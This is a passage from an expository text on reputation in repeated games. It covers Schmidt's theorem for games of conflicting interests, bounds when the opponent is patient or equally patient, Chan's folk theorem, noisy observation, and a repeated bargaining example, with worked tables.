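The indifferent type matters only because of what she would do after a deviation that never happens. She plays U like the other types, so the opponent cannot rule her out from what he observes, and the normal type cannot distinguish herself. The indifferent type also makes the threat credible. Without her, Schmidt finds a Nash equilibrium that is even worse for the normal type, who earns only 5. In it, the opponent alternates between L and R, and both remaining types would play D forever after any deviation. This equilibrium is not sequential, because a sequential equilibrium requires every type to act optimally even after unexpected histories, and the committed type would never carry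 out this threat.

The normal type's loss is small in this example because when her opponent plays R, his payoff falls as much as hers. Mailath and Samuelson add a third action for him, which yields him 9 against U but can leave her with a very low payoff. If her payoff from it is −7, she averages 1.5 in an equilibrium in which he alternates between L and this action. He averages 9.5, again more than the 9.1 he would expect if he deviated. As her payoff from the third action falls from −7 towards −8, her average falls towards 1, which is her payoff from D and R.

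### Conflicting interests

Threats of this kind cannot work if the commitment action already holds the opponent to his minmax payoff, because no punishment can make him worse off. Schmidt calls a game with this property a game of conflicting interests. The chain-store game is an example. If the monopolist always fights, the entrant gets at most 0, which he can guarantee himself by staying out.

For these games, the theorem that Schmidt published in 1993 restores the guarantee. If the committed type has prior probability $\mu^*>0$, then for every $\delta_2<1$ there is a number $\kappa$ such that the normal type's payoff in every Nash equilibrium satisfies

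$$v\;\ge\;\delta_1^{\kappa}u_1^*+(1-\delta_1^{\kappa})\,u_m .$$

The terms $u_1^*$ and $u_m$ mean the same as in the 1989 bound. As in the 1989 theorem, $\kappa$ does not depend on $\delta_1$ or on the other possible types, but here it does depend on $\delta_2$.

The proof begins with a period in which the uninformed player does not play a best reply to $a_1^*$. If she takes $a_1^*$ in that period, he gets at least $g$ less than his minmax payoff, for some $g>0$. He will accept this loss only if he expects to recover it later. He never gets more than his minmax payoff while she keeps taking $a_1^*$, so he can recover the loss only in a period in which she takes a different action.

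Let $R$ be the difference between the highest payoff he can get in any period and the payoff he settles for today, which is at least $g$ below his minmax. Suppose that in each of the next $M$ periods, counting the current one, he gives her a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of departing from $a_1^*$ for the first time. A departure can raise his payoff by at most $R$ in every period from then on, which is worth $R/(1-\delta_2)$. Adding up the possible dates, departures within $M$ periods are worth at most $\varepsilon R/(1-\delta_2)^2$ to him today. Anything that happens later is worth at most $\delta_2^M R/(1-\delta_2)$. Together these must cover the loss:

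$$g\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon R}{(1-\delta_2)^2}+\frac{\delta_2^{M}R}{1-\delta_2}.$$

Because he discounts the future, the last term is smaller than $g$ if $M$ is large enough. The inequality then sets a positive lower limit on $\varepsilon$,

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;(1-\delta_2)^2\,\frac{g}{R}-(1-\delta_2)\,\delta_2^{M}.$$

So whenever he fails to play a best reply, he must assign $a_1^*$ a probability of at most $1-\varepsilon$ in at least one of the next $M$ periods, where $\varepsilon$ is now this lower limit. If he randomises, the argument applies to each plan he might follow, since he would not use a plan worth less than his minmax payoff.

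By the counting lemma, the informed player can surprise him in this way at most $\ln\mu^*/\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ times if she always takes $a_1^*$. Each surprise can account for at most $M$ periods without a best reply, so

$$\kappa = M\,\frac{\ln\mu^*}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} .$$

The rest of the proof is the same as in Fudenberg and Levine (1989). If $\delta_2$ is 0, we can take $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=g/R$, and the formula gives the count for short-lived opponents.

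Schmidt notes that for games of conflicting interests the result also holds when moves are sequential. In the purchase game, the opponent can defeat a reputation by choosing an action that hides the informed player's response. Under conflicting interests, such an action can't give him more than his minmax payoff, so it doesn't threaten her.

### How the opponent's patience weakens the bound

A more patient opponent can wait longer for a reward, which makes $M$ larger. He also accepts a loss for a smaller chance of a reward, which makes $\varepsilon$ smaller. Schmidt's $\kappa$ therefore grows very fast with $\delta_2$. In the chain-store game with $b=1/2$, $g=1/2$ and $R=1$. At a prior of 0.1 and $\delta_2=0.9$, the formula gives a bound of about 25,000 entries even with the most favourable $M$.

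For Schmidt's purposes $\kappa$ only has to be finite. A direct calculation, which is not part of Schmidt's proof, gives a much smaller number. Let $G$ be the most the uninformed player can get in one period above his minmax payoff, and let $Y_t$ be the amount by which his expected average payoff from period $t$ on falls short of that maximum. Let $\mu_t$ be his belief in the committed type and $\pi_t$ the probability he gives to $a_1^*$. If he fails to play a best reply in period $t$, then

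$$Y_t\;\ge\;\pi_t\left[(1-\delta_2)(G+g)+\delta_2Y_{t+1}\right],$$

because his shortfall cannot be negative if she departs from $a_1^*$, and is at least $G+g$ today if she doesn't. He always expects at least his minmax payoff, so $Y_{t+1}$ is at most $G$. Dividing by $\mu_t=\pi_t\mu_{t+1}$ gives

$$\frac{Y_t}{\mu_t}\;\ge\;\left(1+(1-\delta_2)\frac gG\right)\frac{Y_{t+1}}{\mu_{t+1}} .$$

The ratio $Y_t/\mu_t$ thus shrinks by at least this factor each time he fails to play a best reply, and the same steps with $g=0$ show that it never grows in other periods. It starts no higher than $G/\mu^*$. It can't fall below $G$, because against the committed type his shortfall is at least $G$. The number of periods without a best reply is therefore at most

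$$n\;\le\;\frac{\ln(1/\mu^*)}{\ln\left(1+(1-\delta_2)\,g/G\right)} .$$

In the chain-store game, $G$ is 1/2, so at $\delta_2=0.99$ the limit is 231, the same as in the example of the hopeful entrant. The table uses a prior of 0.1 and a monopolist that earns 2 when the entrant stays out and −1 when it fights.

| Entrant's $\delta_2$ | Most entries, Schmidt's $\kappa$ | Most entries, direct calculation | Floor at $\delta_1=0.999$ | Floor at $\delta_1=0.9999$ |
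|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | about 90 | 5 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | about 25,000 | 24 | 1.93 | 1.99 |
| 0.99 | about 39 million | 231 | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| 0.999 | about 50 billion | 2,303 | −0.70 | 1.38 |

The floors come from the direct calculation. When both players are patient, they depend almost entirely on the ratio of $1-\delta_1$ to $1-\delta_2$. The floor is about 1.38 when $1-\delta_2$ is ten times $1-\delta_1$, and about 1.93 when it is a hundred times $1-\delta_1$. When the players are equally patient, the floor is useless because the monopolist can get 0 by always giving way. Schmidt's theorem therefore holds $\delta_2$ fixed while $\delta_1$ tends to 1. If $\delta_2$ also tends to 1, $\delta_1$ must approach 1 faster.

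### What the uninformed player may still earn

In the chain-store game, the theorem doesn't force the entrant's payoff down to 0, even though the commitment payoff is the most that the monopolist can get and the entrant gets 0 whenever the monopolist receives it. The entrant may do well in early periods that matter a lot to him but hardly at all to the monopolist. Schmidt credits Eric van Damme with this observation.

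Suppose the monopolist gives way to entry for 100 periods and the entrant stays out from then on. With $\delta_1=0.9999$ and $\delta_2=0.99$, the monopolist's average payoff is about 1.98, above her floor of 1.93, so the payoff bound alone does not exclude this path. The entrant's average is about 0.32, nearly two-thirds of the most he could get. Because the two players discount the future at different rates, a tight bound on her payoff can still allow a wide range of payoffs for him.

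### Why the condition is necessary

Many games of economic interest fail Schmidt's condition. In the product-choice game, the customer gets 3 when the firm commits to high effort, but his minmax payoff is 1. When two firms compete by choosing quantities, the leader's best commitment leaves the follower with a profit, although the leader could hold him to zero by producing more. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. This game satisfies the condition, but the resulting payoff bound is trivial because the best fixed action to commit to is defection, which earns the informed player only her minmax payoff.

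The theorem still applies to an action that minmaxes the opponent, even if it is not the best commitment. For the product-choice firm, that action is low effort, which again gives a lower bound of only 1.

Schmidt proves that the condition cannot be dropped. Take any stage game in which the commitment payoff is above the informed player's minmax payoff and the commitment action gives her opponent more than his own minmax payoff. However close to 1 the probability of the normal type is, there is a list of types that includes the committed one, and a sequential equilibrium in which the normal type's payoff stays a fixed distance below the commitment payoff as $\delta_1$ tends to 1. This is true for every sufficiently high $\delta_2$, so being much more patient than her opponent does not guarantee the informed player a payoff close to the commitment payoff.

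The construction generalises the counterexample. In every $m$-th period the opponent takes an action that the informed player dislikes, because he fears what an indifferent type would do otherwise. If the indifferent type is unlikely, the opponent will do this only rarely, so the informed player loses little. In the coordination game, if the indifferent type has probability 0.005, the opponent would play R in at most about 0.45% of periods, and at that frequency the normal type loses about 0.045 per period.

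She can lose far more without any indifferent type, as Celentani and colleagues show in another game with a shared best outcome.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| D | 0, −2 | 1, −1 |

The informed player is committed to C with probability 0.001 and otherwise normal. Her discount factor is at least as high as the uninformed player's, and both are at least 0.99. In the equilibrium that Celentani and colleagues construct, she always plays C, and he plays c or d according to a public coin toss each period. Both get 1 on average, half of what commitment would earn her.

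If the uninformed player plays c when the coin calls for d, a punishment phase begins. At $\delta_2=0.99$ it lasts up to 91 periods, in each of which he plays d and expects D with probability 6%. If he tries c during the phase and meets D, both players switch to the stage game's mixed equilibrium, which is worth −2/3 to him. If he gets through the phase without seeing D, they play C and c forever. The whole punishment is worth at most 0.81 to him, so he prefers to obey the coin. The normal type carries out the punishment herself, and she is willing to randomise because later play makes her indifferent between C and D.

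Schmidt left open whether a sequential equilibrium could hold the normal type well below her commitment payoff in the original example if the only other type was the committed one. This game shows that the problem can arise without an odd type whose only role is to punish, but it does not settle the question for Schmidt's payoffs.

### A weaker guarantee for every game

Some protection remains even without conflicting interests. Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas (1996), in *Reputation in perturbed repeated games*, prove that if the informed player may be committed to a pure action $a_1$, then for a fixed $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$ close to 1 she gets at least about

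$$\min\{\,u_1(a_1,\alpha_2)\;:\;u_2(a_1,\alpha_2)\ge\underline v_2\,\}$$

in every Nash equilibrium. Here $\alpha_2$ is any pure or mixed action of the uninformed player and $\underline v_2$ is his minmax payoff. The formula excludes only the replies that leave him with less than this. The reasoning is the same as Schmidt's. If he averages less than his minmax payoff while she plays $a_1$, he must expect her to stop soon, and he can be wrong about that only a limited number of times. If he gets more than his minmax payoff, however, he may go on choosing a bad reply forever.

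In Schmidt's coordination game, the opponent's minmax payoff is 10/11, because the informed player can make him indifferent between L and R by playing U with probability 1/11. Against U he gets 10 from L and nothing from R, so he must play L at least 1/11 of the time to earn his minmax payoff. The informed player's guarantee is then also $10\times\tfrac1{11}$, or about 0.91. That equals her own minmax payoff, so a reputation for playing U adds nothing to what she can already guarantee herself.

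The next table compares this game with others. In the battle of the sexes, which Mailath and Samuelson use as an illustration, the players get 3 and 1 if they coordinate on her favourite outcome, 1 and 3 if they coordinate on his, and 0 each otherwise.

| Game | Commitment payoff | Informed player's minmax | Guarantee from the commitment action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain store | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Battle of the sexes | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
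| Schmidt's coordination game | 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Product choice | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the chain-store game, staying out is the entrant's only reply to fighting that gives him his minmax payoff, so the formula gives Schmidt's bound. In the product-choice game, both of the customer's replies to high effort give him more than his minmax payoff, so the formula does not restrict his reply. A single long-lived customer may therefore keep buying the standard product even after the firm has earned a reputation with him for high effort.

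Cripps and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, in the sense that some lists of types allow equilibria arbitrarily close to it. In the coordination game, for example, if the indifferent type has probability $\rho$ and punishes with D, a very patient opponent expects about $10-9\rho$ from departing from the equilibrium. Both players' payoffs can therefore fall to just above that level, which is 9.1 at $\rho=0.1$ and 5.5 at $\rho=0.5$. The level approaches 1 as $\rho$ approaches 1, or 10/11 if the indifferent type randomises to minmax the opponent. The loss in Schmidt's example is so mild because the prior probability there is 0.1.

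### Types that punish

If fear of punishment keeps the opponent from playing his best reply, perhaps a committed type could use the threat of punishment to make him play it. Cripps and colleagues show that adding types with more complicated strategies does not raise their bound, as long as the strategies are finitely complicated. Mailath and Samuelson describe a type, due to Evans and Thomas, that gets around this limit by punishing for longer and longer.

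In Schmidt's game, this type would start by playing U. When the opponent first fails to play L, it plays D for one period and returns to U. After his next failure it plays D for two periods, then for three, and so on. An opponent who keeps refusing to play L eventually gets little more than 1 per period. Playing L gives him at least a chance of 10 in every period. With a prior of 0.1 on the punishing type, L is worth about 1.8 to him even if all other types then hold him to his minmax payoff. If he is patient enough, he therefore triggers only a limited number of punishments, and an even more patient informed player can secure nearly 10.

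This guarantee requires a patient opponent, whereas in Schmidt's theorem an opponent's patience only hurts the informed player. It also depends on a type whose punishments grow without limit, and it is harder to see why an opponent would suspect such a type than one that repeats a single action, which is natural in many settings. Mailath and Samuelson conclude that the theory needs a better account of which commitment types are likely.

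### When the opponent's actions are hard to see

In Schmidt's counterexample, the uninformed player never finds out how the informed player would react to L in an R period, because he never plays L then. Noise would let him find out by accident. Celentani and colleagues assume that both players see only a random signal of what happened, and that the uninformed player's action affects the probabilities of the signals but not which signals are possible. Every response in the informed player's strategy then occurs occasionally, so he learns what she does in situations he would otherwise avoid.

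Suppose that in Schmidt's game 1% of the opponent's intended R's come out as L. An accidental L then occurs in about one period in 2,000. If she responds with U each time, he becomes less afraid of the indifferent type, and eventually he can play L in every period. But she must be patient enough to wait for many such accidents, and with an error rate of 0.1% they come only about once in 20,000 periods. Celentani and colleagues note that their result holds for any amount of noise, but that less noise requires a more patient informed player.

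Their theorem makes three further assumptions:

- The signals identify the informed player's actions, whatever her opponent does.
- Some outcome gives the opponent more than his minmax payoff, calculated with pure actions.
- Every pure strategy that depends on a fixed number of recent periods has a type committed to it.

In every Nash equilibrium, a sufficiently patient informed player then gets nearly as much as she could by publicly committing to the best pure strategy for a long finite game. As the uninformed player's discount factor $\delta_2$ also approaches 1, with her discount factor $\delta_1$ always much closer to 1, this commitment payoff rises to the highest payoff she can get while he gets at least his pure minmax payoff.

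The proof divides time into long blocks. The informed player copies a type that restarts the same plan in each block. By the 1992 learning argument, her opponent can seriously mispredict the outcomes of only a limited number of blocks. Every signal is always possible, so if he predicts a block's outcomes correctly, he also knows her plan for every contingency. He discounts the future, so what he expects after enough blocks has little effect on his play now. In the blocks he predicts well, he therefore plays almost a best reply to the plan, including its rewards and punishments.

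The informed player can use rewards and punishments to earn more than her stage-game commitment payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma that Celentani and colleagues use, both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Her stage-game commitment payoff is 0, and the bounds for perfectly observed actions guarantee her no more than that. If each player's action instead goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, her guarantee approaches $3/2-2\varepsilon$, which is 1.48 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. She would get this if he always cooperated and she cooperated only every other period. He accepts this because his average payoff then equals his minmax payoff, and he is strictly willing if her plan gives him slightly more.

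Pei considers noisy observation a reasonable assumption for competing firms, which may not see each other's decisions directly, but an unreasonable one for buyers and sellers. A buyer knows what price the seller asked, and the seller knows whether the buyer accepted it.

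## Two equally patient players

When the two players are equally patient, Schmidt's theorem gives no useful lower bound on the informed player's payoff. She might still do well in every equilibrium, and in some games a better argument does give a higher bound. In most others, there are equilibria in which a reputation earns her almost nothing.

### Why the order of limits matters

As a player becomes more patient, a delay of fixed length matters less to their payoff, but a delay that grows with patience may not. The first 100 periods have 63% of the weight in a player's payoff at $\delta=0.99$, and so do the first 1,000 periods at $\delta=0.999$. The payoff a patient player loses while building a reputation therefore becomes negligible only if the time it takes grows more slowly than $1/(1-\delta)$.

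In Schmidt's theorem, the uninformed player's fixed discount factor limits how long learning takes, and the informed player then becomes as patient as necessary. If both players have the same discount factor $\delta$, raising it also makes the uninformed player more willing to accept losses today, so learning may slow down as fast as patience grows. Cripps and Thomas (2000), in *Some Asymptotic Results in Discounted Repeated Games of One-Sided Incomplete Information*, point out that when the informed player is far more patient, her possible payoffs in the limit are the same for every prior that gives each type some probability, whereas both the speed of learning and the prior matter when the players are equally patient.

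For the same reason, results for games without discounting, in which players care only about long-run averages, may not hold when players discount, even if they are patient. *Bayesian repeated games and reputation* (2015) finds that one description of equilibrium payoffs is correct without discounting but fails for patient players who discount.

### A game with a shared best outcome

The simplest failure occurs in a game where the players have no conflict of interest. The informed player chooses U or D, and her payoff is listed first.

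| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The informed player is either normal or committed to U, and the prior probability of the committed type is $\mu^*$. A short-lived opponent would always play L, because it gives him 1 if she plays U and leaves him no worse off if she plays D. She would then get 1 from the first period on.

Thomas and Cripps (1997), in *Reputation and Perfection in Repeated Common Interest Games*, proved that an equally patient opponent can hold her close to her minmax payoff, which is 0 here, even in equilibria where every threat is credible. The construction Pei gives for this game starts with a learning phase of $N$ periods, in which the opponent plays R and the normal type randomises between U and D.

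- If she plays U in all $N$ periods, the players play U and L forever.
- If she plays D for the first time while he plays R, they play D and R for the rest of the phase, and then U and L forever.
- If she plays D for the first time while he plays L, they play D and R forever.

The threat in the last line is credible because D and R are best replies to each other.

Let $k$ be the number of periods left in the phase, including the current one. The normal type gets nothing until the phase ends and 1 per period afterwards, whichever action she chooses, so she is willing to randomise. The opponent gets $\delta^k$ if he plays R. If he plays L, he gets $1-\delta+\delta^k$ when she plays U and nothing when she plays D. He therefore plays R as long as the probability of U is at most

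$$\frac{\delta^k}{1-\delta+\delta^k}.$$

In the last period of the phase this limit is $\delta$. A 1% chance of D is enough to deter him from playing L at $\delta=0.99$, and a 0.1% chance is enough at $\delta=0.999$, because L gains him only one period's payoff and he loses all his future payoffs if he is wrong.

Because D is so unlikely, seeing U teaches him very little. By the counting lemma, the product of his forecasts of U over the whole phase must be at least $\mu^*$. If she plays D with just the probability needed to deter him, the logarithm of this product is at least $-(1-\delta)\sum_{k=1}^{N}\delta^{-k}$, which equals $1-\delta^{-N}$. The phase can therefore last $N$ periods whenever $\delta^{-N}-1\le\ln(1/\mu^*)$, or

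$$\delta^N\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1+\ln(1/\mu^*)}.$$

Her payoff is $\delta^N$, so it can be as low as the right-hand side, apart from rounding $N$ to a whole number.

| Prior of the committed type | Longest delay at $\delta=0.99$ | Longest delay at $\delta=0.999$ | Her payoff at $\delta=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 118 | 1,194 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 171 | 1,722 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | 205 | 2,066 | 0.13 |
| 0.000001 | 268 | 2,694 | 0.07 |

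The delay grows about tenfold when $1-\delta$ falls tenfold, so more patience does not help her. For a given prior, though, this construction cannot reduce her payoff to 0. Reducing it below 0.1 requires a prior below about 0.00012. The theorem therefore requires both a high discount factor and a small prior.

Pei adds that the result fails if some committed type randomises over all its actions. This is probably because the opponent could then never be sure that D will follow D. The result also fails if the players can renegotiate, since playing D and R forever hurts both. The construction extends to other games with a pure outcome that is strictly best for both players, provided the opponent has some action against which the commitment action is not her only best reply.

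### Why the chain-store game is different

Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer (2005), in *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests*, compare the common-interest game with this version of the chain-store game.

| | Stay out | Enter |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 2, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Give way | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the entrant enters for one last time, and one more fight would persuade him to stay out forever. A normal monopolist that randomises must be indifferent. Fighting gives it nothing today and 2 per period from tomorrow, which is worth $2\delta$. Giving way must then be worth $2\delta$ as well. The two payoffs in this game never add up to more than 2, so the entrant gets at most $2(1-\delta)$ when the monopolist gives way. When it fights, he loses $1-\delta$ and gets nothing afterwards. He can always get 0 by staying out, so if $q$ is the probability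 that the monopolist gives way, he enters only if

$$2(1-\delta)\,q\;\ge\;(1-\delta)(1-q),$$

which requires $q\ge\tfrac13$. The discount factor cancels. However patient the players are, the chance of giving way must be at least one third, so the last fight raises the belief in the committed type by at least half.

The common-interest opponent was deterred by the threat of losing everything, and the normal type's indifference does not limit that loss, because it follows an action the opponent never takes. The entrant, by contrast, already gets his minmax payoff by staying out, so only a reward can make him enter, and the reward must be small because the monopolist has to get nearly 2.

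The argument extends to earlier entries by a direct calculation, separate from the published proof, for equilibria in which the entrant comes in for certain throughout the learning phase. With $k$ entries left, the monopolist can get $2\delta^k$ by fighting them all, so the entrant's reward when the monopolist gives way is at most $2(1-\delta^k) \le 2k(1-\delta)$. If the entrant just breaks even each time, the monopolist must give way with probability at least $1/(2k+1)$. Each fight then multiplies the entrant's belief in the committed type by at least $(2k+1)/(2k)$, and any other arrangement makes him learn faster. Over $K$ fights, the belief grows by a factor of at least about $1.13\sqrt K$.

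With a prior of 0.1, there can be at most 77 entries, whatever the discount factor. The monopolist then gets at least 1.85 at $\delta=0.999$ and 1.98 at $\delta=0.9999$. In the common-interest game with the same prior, the delay is 1,194 periods at $\delta=0.999$ and 11,946 at $\delta=0.9999$, and the payoff is about 0.30 in both cases. The limit on entries is much larger for rarer types (7,853 for a prior of 0.01), but it still doesn't depend on patience.

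### The theorem for strictly conflicting interests

A game has strictly conflicting interests if every best reply to the commitment action gives the informed player the highest payoff she can get while her opponent gets at least his minmax payoff, and gives him exactly his minmax payoff. He must also get his minmax payoff in any other outcome that is equally good for her. Cripps and colleagues prove that in such games, if the committed type is the only alternative to the normal one, the normal type's payoff in every Nash equilibrium tends to this maximum as the common discount factor tends to 1. If other types are possible too, for any prior on the committed type she still gets within any given distance of the maximum if the players are patient enough and the other types unlikely enough.

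Among the plans the opponent might follow in equilibrium, the proof takes the one with the most periods in which he does not play a best reply. This plan must be worth at least his minmax payoff at every date, and the normal type's incentives limit what he can gain when she departs from the commitment action. These conditions form a list of linear inequalities that has no solution if the plan has too many periods without a best reply. The general bound is very loose. For the chain-store game with a prior of 0.1, it allows more than $10^{86}$ such periods.

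Unlike the 1989 floor, this bound is not uniform, because it requires the other types to be unlikely. Cripps and colleagues describe a type that handsomely rewards the opponent if he fails to play a best reply for long enough that discounting halves the value of future payoffs. That takes 69 periods at $\delta=0.99$ and 693 at $\delta=0.999$. If he thinks this type is very likely, he is willing to hold out that long, however patient he is, and the normal type's average discounted payoff falls by half of her per-period loss from his bad replies.

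The theorem also requires the opponent's motives to be known. In the chain-store game, suppose the entrant might also be committed to entering. The monopolist's best reply to entry is to give way, which gives the entrant his highest payoff, 1, and the monopolist its minmax payoff, also 1. If the theorem applied to both players, it would guarantee the entrant nearly 1 and the monopolist nearly 2, but no outcome gives them both these payoffs. Cripps and colleagues see one-sided private information as replacing the difference in patience in Schmidt's theorem. They conjecture that if both sides had private types, play would begin with a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give in.

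### Chan's folk theorem and its exceptions

Chan's *On the Non-Existence of Reputation Effects in Two-Person Infinitely-Repeated Games* (2000) shows that the common-interest game is the usual case. The opponent tries to screen out the normal type by choosing an action that lowers that type's payoff from copying the committed type. If the players are comparably patient and the committed type is unlikely enough, this screening can take so long that the reputation isn't worth building.

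In Pei's statement of the folk theorem for equally patient players, the normal type can get any feasible payoff strictly above her minmax payoff in some sequential equilibrium, if the prior on the committed type is small enough and the discount factor is high enough. With a single, equally patient customer, the product-choice firm can therefore earn anything from just above 1 to just below 8/3, as it could when the customer knew its type. Chan also proves that the folk theorem still holds when both players have a small amount of private information.

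The theorem has two exceptions. The first is games with strictly conflicting interests, where the result of Cripps and colleagues applies. The second is games in which the commitment action is strictly dominant for the informed player in the stage game and every best reply to it gives her the highest payoff she can get while her opponent gets at least the minmax payoff.

A small change turns the common-interest game into one of these dominant-action games. Suppose the informed player gets 0.1 instead of 0 from U when her opponent plays R. Take the last period in which the normal type might reveal herself by playing D. Playing U gives her 0.1 today and 1 in every later period, while D gives her 0 today and at most 1 in each later period. She therefore certainly plays U, so this can't be the last period of learning. The same argument then rules out each earlier period, so there is no learning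 phase.

The argument also works with 0.001 in place of 0.1, so the prediction for this game depends on whether a payoff is exactly zero. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't qualify, even though defection is dominant, because the reply to defection gives the informed player 0, and she could get up to 3/2 while her opponent still gets his minmax payoff.

### When the other type has ordinary payoffs

The folk theorem does not depend on types that follow a fixed rule. Cripps and Thomas study types with ordinary payoffs, and one of their examples uses the battle of the sexes. In that example, the other type earns 1 whenever she plays her part in the normal type's favourite outcome, whatever her opponent does, and 0 otherwise. Commitment guaranteed the normal type at least 2.25 in this game against a much less patient opponent, compared with a minmax payoff of 0.75.

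The equilibrium is easiest to build from the end.

1. In the final phase he goes along with her favourite outcome forever, which gives the normal type 3 and him 1.
2. Before that, he holds out for a while, and both get nothing. He is willing to do this until the delay has cut his own payoff to his minmax payoff, 0.75. Her payoff is then 2.25.
3. Before the delay, the normal type gives in with an overall probability of one half. If she does, they move to an equilibrium that still gives her 2.25 but gives him 1.75, since their payoffs can add up to 4. His expected payoff rises to 1.25.
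4. Because he now expects more, he can hold out for longer. An earlier delay brings him back to 0.75 and her down to 1.35.
5. Another chance of her giving in raises his payoff to 1.70, and a further delay brings hers down to 0.75. His is still about 0.94.

A player who never gives in passes both tests with probability 1/4, so the equilibrium exists whenever the prior on the other type is at most 1/4. In total he holds out for about 138 periods at $\delta=0.99$ and 1,386 at $\delta=0.999$. Bringing her payoff down to the minmax doesn't require a tiny prior, as it does in the common-interest game.

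Cripps and Thomas prove the general result for Nash equilibria. If one type is likely enough and both players are patient enough, almost any pair of payoffs possible when the opponent knows he faces that type is also approximately possible when he doesn't know. They assume that outcomes exist that give the opponent strictly more than his minmax payoff whichever type he faces, and give every type strictly more than it could get against a single strategy that punishes all types at once.

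This assumption excludes types whose interests are directly opposed to the opponent's. It also excludes the committed type in the chain-store game, because the entrant can never get more than 0 from a monopolist that always fights. Cripps and colleagues use this to explain why the two theorems don't contradict each other.

### Noisy observation and sequential moves

In the common-interest game, the delay depends entirely on the threat that follows D and L. Atakan and Ekmekci (2009), in *Reputation with Long Run Players and Imperfect Observation*, show that this threat fails if the informed player sees her opponent's action only through a noisy signal, even if he still sees her actions perfectly. The noise can be arbitrarily small, but it must have full support, meaning that every signal is possible after every action.

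In the last period of the learning phase, the normal type is willing to play D only if her expected payoff afterwards is about 1, the highest she can get. Even when he plays R, she sometimes receives the signal for L. If a long punishment followed that signal, it would hurt her too, and her expected payoff would be too low. So her payoff after that signal must also be about 1, and only the shared best outcome pays that much. He therefore faces almost no punishment for playing L.

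Atakan and Ekmekci's theorem covers stage games that meet two conditions. Every best reply to the commitment action gives the informed player the highest payoff she can get while her opponent gets at least his minmax payoff, and his payoff is the same in every outcome that gives her this maximum. These games include the common-interest game, the battle of the sexes and all games with strictly conflicting interests. In every Nash equilibrium, her payoff tends to the maximum as the common discount factor tends to 1.

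The other types can be any finite or countable set whose members follow rules with finitely many internal states, and they don't need to be unlikely. Noise again exposes how each type responds, so the opponent can eventually tell these types apart from the committed type. The payoff bound in the proof weakens as the rarest signal becomes less likely, so a very accurate signal requires much more patience.

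A second theorem covers games where no single action is worth committing to.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| D | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the informed player always plays U, her opponent plays R and she gets nothing. If she could see his actions, she could punish each R with two periods of D. He would then average 2/3 from playing R and 1 from playing L, so he would play L and she would get 3. If she sees only noisy signals of his actions, she has to review his record over long blocks of periods and punish him only when it is bad enough.

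No fixed level of accuracy in these reviews secures nearly 3 for every prior, so Atakan and Ekmekci add a type whose reviews become ever more accurate. A patient player who copies this type secures nearly 3. Like the type whose punishments grow without limit, it is hard to believe, and its rule is far more complicated than those of the other types the theorem allows.

Pei reports a 2012 result by Atakan and Ekmekci for games in which the players move one after the other and see every move. The guarantee then holds under strictly conflicting interests, and also in games where the informed player's best outcome gives her opponent more than his minmax payoff. Suppose the opponent in the common-interest game moves first and plays L. The informed player sees this before she acts, and she can expect nearly 1 by continuing to play U. She would punish him only if that were also worth nearly 1 to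 her, and then the punishment would hardly hurt him. When they move at the same time, she can play D without knowing that he has played L, so she never has to choose the punishment deliberately. This result restricts the possible types more than the noisy version does, and it requires a refinement of Nash equilibrium.

### Relative patience and class of game

The table assumes a positive prior on the committed type, simultaneous moves and, except in the last column, actions that both players see. "Full" means that the floor tends to the commitment payoff. "Weaker" refers to the guarantee that Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas proved, which is sometimes no higher than the informed player's minmax payoff. "None" means that, when the prior is small, some equilibria give her close to her minmax payoff.

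| Class of game | Short-lived opponent | Long-lived but much less patient opponent | Equally patient opponent | Equally patient opponent, whose actions she sees with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly conflicting interests (chain store) | Full | Full | Full, if only her type is private and other types are unlikely | Full |
| Conflicting interests, but not strictly (prisoner's dilemma, where the full bound is only her minmax payoff) | Full | Full | None | Not covered |
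| Commitment action is dominant and earns her highest payoff (common interest with 0.1 for U against R) | Full | Weaker | Full in perfect equilibria, if the committed type is the only other type | Full |
| Commitment action earns her highest payoff but is not dominant, and he gets more than his minmax payoff (common interest, battle of the sexes) | Full | Weaker | None | Full |
| Commitment action earns her less than her highest payoff, and he gets more than his minmax payoff (product choice) | Full | Weaker | None | Not covered |

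## Repeated bargaining with a patient uninformed seller

In the price-offer game with short-lived sellers, a small chance that the buyer is a committed low type guarantees a very patient high type nearly 1 per period. Here one seller stays for the whole game and has a new unit to sell each period. He still has no costs and names a price between 0 and 2. Only the buyer knows whether she values the good at 2 or 1. Her discount factor is $\delta_1$ and his is $\delta_2$.

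The payoffs, equilibria and price paths calculated here for this game are worked examples, not published results. *Infinitely Repeated Rental Model with Incomplete Information* (Ma 1994) is the closest published analysis. It describes all Nash equilibrium payoffs in a rental game with two buyer types and no discounting.

### A committed low type and a patient seller

Schmidt's guarantee against a long-lived opponent requires conflicting interests, which the price-offer game lacks. If the buyer commits to accepting only prices up to 1, the seller's best reply is to ask 1, which earns him 1 per period. His minmax payoff is only 0, because the buyer can refuse every offer. Since the seller would lose his earnings if the buyer stopped buying, a threat to do so can influence the prices he asks.

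The weaker guarantee that Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas proved in 1996 covers games without conflicting interests, but here it gives the high type only 0, which she could get by never buying. It rules out only replies that give the seller less than his minmax payoff of 0. If he asks 2 forever and the buyer always refuses, both he and the high type get 0. A tougher commitment, such as paying at most 0.01, doesn't help the buyer, because the seller still gets 0 if he always asks for more.

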